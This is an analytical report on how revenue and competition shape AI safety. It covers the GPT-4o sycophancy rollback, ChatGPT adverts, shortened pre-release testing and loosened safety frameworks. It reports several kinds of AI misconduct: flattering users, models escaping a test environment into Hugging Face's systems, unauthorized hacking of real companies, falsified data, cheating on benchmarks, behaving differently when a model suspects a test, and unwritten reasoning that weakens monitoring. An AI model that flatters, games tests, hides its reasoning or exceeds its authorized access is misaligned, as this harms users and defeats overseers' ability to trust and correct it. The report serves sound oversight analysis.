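Advertising ties revenue more directly to time spent, because every extra message is another chance to show an advert. The topic also matters, because most advertisers in ChatGPT now pay for a click or for a result such as a sale. A conversation about which laptop to buy is therefore worth more to OpenAI than an equally long one about history.

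Businesses pay for work they can rely on. If a model makes mistakes in a company's accounts, the company has to correct them and may switch to a rival.

Many businesses pay for models by usage, so developers earn more when customers use them more. The price is usually set per token, which is a short piece of text. At $10 per million tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens brings in one cent, while a programming task that uses five million tokens brings in $50. Customers run more of these long tasks if nobody has to supervise the model. The developer therefore has a reason to train models that work for hours without stopping to ask permission, which leaves people fewer chances to catch a mistake. It could also earn more from a model that uses more tokens than it needs, at least until customers noticed the extra cost.

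### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. Several reward signals score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

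A small increase in the weight given to user approval can make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on quality and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total and quality for the rest, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.66. Raising approval's share to 40% puts the flattering answer ahead, at 0.72 to 0.64.

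The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about flattery. None of OpenAI's pre-release checks tested for flattery. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI released the update because users liked it.

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to block future releases that behaved badly, even if users liked them.

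OpenAI doesn't mention revenue in its explanation, and nothing suggests that a shortage of cash caused the mistake. Users' approval also differs from the time they spend, since a user can like a short answer. But a company that wants people to keep using its product will care whether they like it, and this update showed that training on their approval can make a model worse for them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the flattery was obvious, but a smaller shift in the same direction might have gone unnoticed.

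### Adverts in ChatGPT

In December 2025, OpenAI declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, which delayed the introduction of adverts and other ways of raising revenue, according to PPC Land.

OpenAI announced adverts in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026 and began testing them in the US on 9 February. They appear below answers for adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) gives wider access to AI as the reason for the adverts. It promises that adverts will not influence answers, and that OpenAI will not sell users' data to advertisers or optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

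Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) describes the ad test as part of an effort to broaden the company's income before a possible stock-market listing. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* says that OpenAI wants ads to help cover its AI costs. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) likewise says that ads help pay for the infrastructure behind the free and Go plans. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day.

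By October, ChatGPT had adverts in 83 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that annualized ad revenue was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The later figure may be inflated because Cyber Monday is a busy day for online shopping.

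OpenAI had told investors to expect even faster growth. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company forecast $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030. Adverts would earn only about $1.3 billion in 2026 even on the generous assumption that they brought in money at a yearly rate of $1 billion from launch until the end of August, $2 billion from September to November and $3 billion in December.

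The 2030 forecast also assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, which works out at about $36 per user. OpenAI now has more than a billion weekly users, so a run-rate of $3 billion is at most $3 per user. To earn twelve times as much from each, OpenAI would have to show more adverts, charge more for each advert or get people to use ChatGPT more. The last of these would conflict with its promise about time spent. Adverts that looked more like answers might also attract more clicks, and *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says OpenAI will explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users. It also says that adverts will stay separate from answers.

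ChatGPT's ad system already uses a lot of personal context. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that works out what a user wants over several messages and runs an auction among advertisers. Even if OpenAI keeps advertisers from seeing the conversation, it can still earn more when users reveal more about themselves.

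When OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT, it barred them near conversations about health, mental health or politics, and from the accounts of users it believed to be under 18. If OpenAI keeps to this rule, advertising is less dangerous, because the company earns nothing directly by prolonging a conversation with someone in distress. It could still benefit if that person got into the habit of using ChatGPT and later asked about a subject where adverts are allowed, such as holidays.

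### Adult content

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to adults. OpenAI justified this as a matter of user freedom, saying it wanted to "treat adult users like adults", and Altman said the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). But Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) notes that the announcement came amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. That timing suggests a commercial motive but does not prove one.

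OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December, postponed it to early 2026, and shelved it indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, reports that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out. It also reports that advisers warned that users could form unhealthy attachments, and that some employees doubted the feature fitted the company's mission.

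OpenAI also couldn't reliably tell who was an adult. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the company's system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and puts the number of underage users at 100 million a week. At that error rate, about 12 million minors could have had access to Adult Mode.

OpenAI said it wanted to study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Money probably mattered too. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", and they preferred that it build tools for businesses. In the same week, OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, which used a lot of compute for the revenue it earned. So OpenAI may have announced the feature partly to earn more revenue, but pressure from investors then helped stop it. The investors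 might have judged differently if the upside had been large.

### Whether engagement still shapes ChatGPT

Outsiders can't check directly whether OpenAI keeps its promise about time spent, because they can't see which reward signals it uses or how much weight each one gets, so the available evidence is indirect.

In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It has tighter limits on content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and it isn't allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) argues that OpenAI could give adults the same protections but doesn't because harmful features are profitable. The claim that OpenAI could do this is persuasive, at least for the rule about feelings. The claim about its motive is speculation, since OpenAI might instead be holding back because many adults would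 object to a chatbot that treated them as 13-year-olds.

The protections may not work well even for teenagers. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, a charity that reviews technology for families, tested the new version and found that its safeguards did not work as promised. But safeguards can fail because they are hard to build, so this result doesn't show that OpenAI weakened them to keep teenagers chatting. A better test would be to ask the same personal questions from accounts with and without adverts for several months and see whether the answers diverged.

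On 14 October, a week after those test results appeared, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Florida had already sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), by Tech Policy Press, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

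Courts have yet to rule on these claims. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, who killed himself at 16. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. OpenAI denies that its product was responsible, according to Fortune (2026). But by March 2026 it was listing such lawsuits among the main risks to its business in a document for investors, so they were already a financial reason for caution.

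### Character.AI

Character.AI, a smaller company whose users chat with invented personalities, depended more heavily on engagement than OpenAI does. It also ran out of money.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him to kill himself. Google was also a defendant, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other families also sued. Also in January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) accused Character.AI of encouraging suicide, self-injury and isolation.

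Under this pressure, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who has worked with some of the families, said the ban didn't change the incentives behind the design, because the chatbots can manipulate adults too. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* quotes her as saying that age limits should have been part of the original release.

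Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the auction for its platform with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3% of that. People with unpaid claims for harm would have to share what is left with the company's other creditors, unless an insurer pays.

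The sale, which still needs a court's approval, includes adult users' data. People had told these chatbots things they might not tell a friend, and 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of users' conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that the service will keep running and that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. When a chatbot company fails, its records can be among its most valuable assets, so users have to consider who might later own their data.

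It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy. The allegations concern a product designed well before Character.AI failed, and the company made its best-known safety change a year before the bankruptcy, even though the change limited its audience. So the case doesn't show a company cutting safety as its money ran out. It fits better with the view that an unsafe product can help ruin the company that sells it, although the penalty came only after children had died.

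### Whether business customers make models safer

OpenAI now earns most of its money from businesses. At the start of 2026, consumers supplied about 60% of its revenue and businesses 40%. By August businesses had overtaken consumers, months earlier than the company expected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) names the programming tool Codex as a key driver of the growth in business revenue. OpenAI shifted toward businesses for openly commercial reasons. Landymore argues that its earlier focus on consumers was less cost-effective than Anthropic's focus on businesses.

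This shift towards business customers could improve safety. Businesses can measure whether a model does its job, and they have little use for flattery. Their payments also make the developer less dependent on adverts and impatient investors, and can fund safety research. OpenAI's retreat from adult content supports this view, since the company wanted to avoid a scandal partly to attract business customers.

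But OpenAI has no obligation to spend the extra revenue on safety, and customers pay for safety mainly to avoid harm to themselves. Businesses also want models that need less supervision. Brockman plans to combine Codex and ChatGPT into one system that carries out tasks independently, which would raise usage but make it harder for people to notice errors in time.

Business customers have also become more careful about cost. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders in August that these customers now focus on "cost per unit of intelligence". OpenAI responded by cutting prices across its range and said its newest model was 54% more efficient at programming tasks.

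If prices fall faster than costs, safety checks take up a larger share of what is left after running costs. Suppose OpenAI charges $1.00 for a task that costs 60 cents to run and 5 cents to check for misuse, leaving a margin of 35 cents. Dropping the check would raise the margin by a seventh. If competition pushes the price down to 80 cents and costs stay the same, the margin is 15 cents, and dropping the check would raise it by a third. A more efficient model relieves this pressure, but only until a rival matches its efficiency and cuts prices.

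## How long and how thoroughly models are tested before release

Shorter testing would be one of the first signs that safety is eroding. But developers publish far more about their test results than about how long the tests took, so the record has large gaps.

### What testing involves

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computers. Automated question sets are cheap, but realistic tests need experts. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic asked specialists to work with the model on two scenarios for up to 16 hours, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Each scenario had 16 participants, so the tests could have taken about 500 hours of expert time before anyone graded the results. A thorough test may also involve fine-tuning the model (training it further on specialist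 data) to find out what a determined user could get from it. That takes custom data, outside experts and compute.

In misuse tests, often called red-teaming, testers try to trick the model into breaking its rules. Better safeguards make this take longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards but several hours for a later model, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Developers and their contractors have automated much of this testing.

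Alignment tests check for bad behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying or ignoring a restriction. Serious cases are rare, so these tests need many runs. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff in a simulation, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34, compared with 73 for the previous model. At the new model's rate of one in 1,600, a test with only 1,000 tasks would more likely than not have found nothing.

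Outside evaluators check developers' work, but they have limited capacity. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests in August 2026 after AI agents in one test acted against real people, and it resumed most testing only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released Astra during that pause, although it was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. AISI did test Astra's alignment in simulations with no real network access.

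### The Financial Times report of April 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had about six months to evaluate GPT-4, which was released two years earlier. OpenAI was about to release o3, a more capable model, and one tester called the haste "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

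The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites sources who said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. They did not blame a lack of money, and OpenAI had just announced a $40 billion funding round. They also said OpenAI had done its fine-tuning tests only on older, weaker models and had run some tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before it is finished.

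OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent those six months both testing GPT-4 and making it safer, so testing took up only part of the time. But one source said that testers had discovered dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into their work, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. Testers with a few days would have needed much faster methods to find them.

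Windows Central cites an earlier report that in 2024 OpenAI sent invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team had tested the model.

### Testing times up to late 2026

Later evidence comes mostly from outside evaluators. METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do on their own, got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 but did not assess the model's alignment. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) for two of them.

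| Model | Known testing time | Outside access | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | About six months | Outside experts | Several, as OpenAI kept changing it |
| o3 (OpenAI, 2025) | Days, for some testers | Unclear | Checkpoints in some tests |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) | Four weeks for METR | METR | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Three days for Apollo | Apollo, AISI and others | Near-final, for Apollo |
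| Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, 2026) | Unknown | METR and AISI | Pre-release version with safeguards off, for AISI |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, 2026) | Unknown | Unclear | Unknown |

These figures don't show a steady decline. METR had access for four weeks before the release but may have spent only part of that time testing. Apollo's three days were one group's share of a larger effort, and OpenAI's own staff had already used Astra internally under restrictions. The figures also leave out the total time that employees at all three companies spend on testing. This gap matters most for Google, which would make a useful comparison because it depends least on investors.

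More testing time just before release would still leave some dangers untested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise while the developer is training it or using it internally. Its example is an incident earlier in 2026 involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's models went beyond their task while attempting difficult hacking problems. Testing before internal use has become stricter. Since the incident, OpenAI has required models of Astra's class to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them widely, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before internal use.

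Outside evaluators are also starting to work inside OpenAI. In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators the same access as employees, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR and two other groups. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

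This is far longer than three days, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) both point out that the access is narrower than Altman promised. Apollo has warned that the limits may prevent it from reaching a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain those limits publicly, so readers will at least be able to judge how far to trust a reassuring report.

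### Staff and compute for safety

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that much and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the same month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

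The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of compute. If OpenAI's total compute tripled each year, a fifth of its 2023 compute would be only about 2% of the total two years later. The broken promise shows that safety researchers lost out to other users of the chips. But OpenAI was growing fast and investors were eager to fund it, so a shortage of cash is not the obvious explanation.

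No comparable public figures show how the share has changed since then. OpenAI says in the Astra system card that it now monitors all of the model's tool use for misbehaviour, at "significant compute cost". Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for security incidents. Both efforts must have used a lot of compute, but both companies' total compute has also grown enormously, so safety's share could have fallen even as the amount rose. Quarterly figures for safety staff and their compute would show whether it did.

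### Whether automation can replace time

OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times was partly right. Automated systems can run tests continuously, and no human team could have replayed 54,218 tasks or read millions of transcripts. When testing for known ways around a model's safeguards, a few days of automated attacks may well find more than months of manual work.

Automation only helps if people choose the right things to test. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed weeks later while gathering material to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, and Anthropic then ran a much larger search.

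A more serious problem is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings. The report also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

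Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 100 real tasks but only one in 10,000 automated tests, because it suspects it is being tested. In 50,000 tests it would misbehave about five times, compared with about 500 times in the same number of real tasks. Running more of the same tests would measure the test rate more precisely, but that rate would still be far below the rate in real use.

It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use, and found that they behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test or an incorrect one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. A model that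 guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

Anthropic's latest model may respond more strongly than its predecessor to being told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative, that added a line telling the model its environment was part of a benchmark. The line reduced cheating by Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, from 34% of runs to 7%. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's audit found that awareness of a test had influenced a substantial choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But the company says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

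Short tests leave evaluators little time to establish whether good results reflect a model's alignment. In Apollo's tests of Astra, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor. But references to being tested appeared in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that, given how often these references appeared and how few days it had for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

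Similarly, AISI was still running follow-up experiments on a worrying result when OpenAI published it and released Astra. In simulated hacking challenges that didn't mention internet access, the model had attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and AISI could not tell how far this explained the attacks.

Testers may also find it harder to detect when a model suspects it is being tested. Without writing down any reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from six minutes for the best earlier model AISI tested. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down may also be able to recognise a test without revealing it in writing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that several properties that let people monitor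 AI are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

More realistic tests are a better remedy than repeating the old ones for longer. When OpenAI replayed its employees' real tasks, Astra showed awareness of being tested in only 9.6% of them, though OpenAI and Apollo may have counted this differently. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor after OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model seemed to suspect a test. That is better evidence than a low score on an obvious test. But building such a simulation takes time and records of real work, so an outside group with three days and no access to those records can't do it.

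## Changes to safety commitments and decisions to hold models back

Safety tests protect people only if developers act on worrying results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each promised in a safety framework to add safeguards to a model, or hold it back, once the model becomes dangerous enough. The companies wrote these promises themselves and can change them. Since 2024 they have loosened several, mostly when money was plentiful. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models they could have trained or sold sooner.

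### How the written rules changed

OpenAI published its first *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The second version has two danger levels. A "High" model could make existing kinds of severe harm much easier, and a "Critical" one could make new kinds possible. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development. These rules mostly clarified the 2023 version, which had four levels. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but the executives responsible for revenue also decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. They can reject the group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a committee of the board.

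Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also ties protections to levels of danger. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the ASL-3 level is partly for models that could "substantially increase" someone's ability to obtain or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must protect models at that level better against theft and misuse. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works similarly.

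The table lists the main revisions.

| Date | Developer | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | "might decide to lower" its safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones | Looser |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adopting its own protections "may depend on whether" other organisations do the same | Mostly clarified, as the first version was tentative |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Looser |
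| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stops tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation, and says more about models that resist human control | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its pledge to pause, and promises regular risk reports | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure |
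| August 2026 | OpenAI | Requires close monitoring when it trains its most capable models | Tighter |

Anthropic made the May 2025 change about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at ASL-3. The timing suggests that Anthropic changed the rule to match the security it already had.

OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its product usage rules. Five months later, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own list of risks. The companies may have disagreed about which kind of policy should cover the risk, so OpenAI's change is weak evidence of whether financial pressure played a part.

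### Exceptions for what rivals do

Within about six months, all three companies had written that a rival's conduct could affect their own safeguards. They reasoned that one company's caution achieves little if customers can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. For example, OpenAI could pay for a safeguard that makes its model refuse to help a terrorist, but the terrorist could still get that help from a rival's equally capable, unguarded model.

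To use its exception, OpenAI requires itself to confirm that the rival's release has changed the risk, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall danger, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic promised that if it used its own exception, it would press the US government to regulate.

The reasoning fails if the rival's model is less capable or harder to obtain, because the terrorist then gains from a second source. It could also lead developers to weaken their safeguards in steps. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a model that blocks 80%. OpenAI could drop to 85% and still be more protective than the rival, and a third developer could then cite OpenAI's change to justify weakening its own safeguards. The condition about overall danger should prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has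 met that condition, and a company that is losing customers to a less careful rival has a reason to decide that it has.

Still, competition is a more likely cause of these exceptions than a shortage of cash. Google DeepMind has such an exception, although its parent company can pay for AI research from advertising. OpenAI added its own just after announcing a $40 billion funding round.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

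In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the safety measures they needed. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic had to stop training once a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain of safety. The new policy allows more flexible responses. It still provides for a delay, but mainly when Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and its leaders see a significant risk of catastrophe.

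One executive said that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company should not be tying itself to the mast. But the reason to tie yourself to a mast is that you expect to be tempted later. A company that can pause whenever it thinks a pause is wise is no longer protected against its own future judgement, which will be under more commercial pressure than it was in 2023.

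Anthropic has a reasonable argument for giving up the pledge. If it alone stopped, less careful companies might take its customers and researchers and reach the same capabilities a few months later. A pledge that the company would have broken under pressure was also worth less than it seemed. Anthropic replaced the pledge with regular risk reports, which help outsiders criticize its decisions but don't let them stop a training run.

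Anthropic had raised $30 billion earlier the same month, so the change is evidence that a well-funded developer will give up a safety commitment because of competition. Boeing likewise hurried the 737 MAX while it was making large profits.

### OpenAI slows down for Astra

OpenAI's framework began to limit the company in the summer of 2026. In July it disclosed that some of its unreleased models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a different model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in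 place, as its framework required.

According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest training run on hold. It began monitoring every token that its most capable models process during reinforcement learning, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

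This monitoring adds about 20% to the compute the work needs, so a training run that would have cost $1 billion now costs about $1.2 billion. OpenAI also applies it when Astra uses tools, so the expense continues after release. For a company with OpenAI's losses, this continuing expense is a more convincing sign of commitment than a short delay.

These decisions count against the simplest version of the claim that financial pressure erodes safety. OpenAI slowed down even though it was preparing for a stock-market listing and was about to ask investors for $30 billion. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic, whose finances were stronger, had said that the safeguards in its risk report made a pause unnecessary.

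But OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. The breach was public, and another one could have scared off customers and investors. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety charity Fathom, told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that without a pause, more researchers would have left. OpenAI had already lost its head of safety systems and several other senior safety staff. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned.

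The delay was also short. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, and it released Astra that month with stronger safeguards. The framework would have faced a harder test if OpenAI had needed half a year to make a model safe enough to release, because a delay that long would have hurt the company commercially.

OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fits the models the company builds. This reason is fair, since several dangers that the original rules treated as theoretical have since occurred. In November, OpenAI set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The revisions so far have made the rules stricter, but changes deserve close attention when a company makes them just as the rules start to cause delays.

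It is less clear who will apply the rules. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the newspaper is right, OpenAI broke up the team while preparing to go public, which is the kind of thing we would expect to see if safety were eroding.

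### Anthropic's delays

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but kept it from the public, partly because the model was so good at getting past computer defences. Fortune (2026) reports that in June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class. Anthropic must have lost some sales during the wait of about two months, but its revenue still more than doubled that quarter. A developer that is short of compute also loses less by holding back a large model, because it could not have served everyone who wanted to use the model.

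Two weeks after saying that no pause was necessary, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training because Claude had taken unauthorized actions. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Moving product staff directly reduces future sales, so the pause probably cost more than one would expect from its length. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called such changes a good first step but told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

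On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three more steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026):

- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
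- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using that model to make future models more capable.

In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

As a rough upper limit, the training delay would cost Anthropic nearly $3 billion in sales in a quarter with $17 billion of revenue. Revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, and if the delay set all of that growth back by six weeks, sales would be about 16% lower than otherwise. The true cost should be much smaller, because Anthropic can keep selling and improving its current models.

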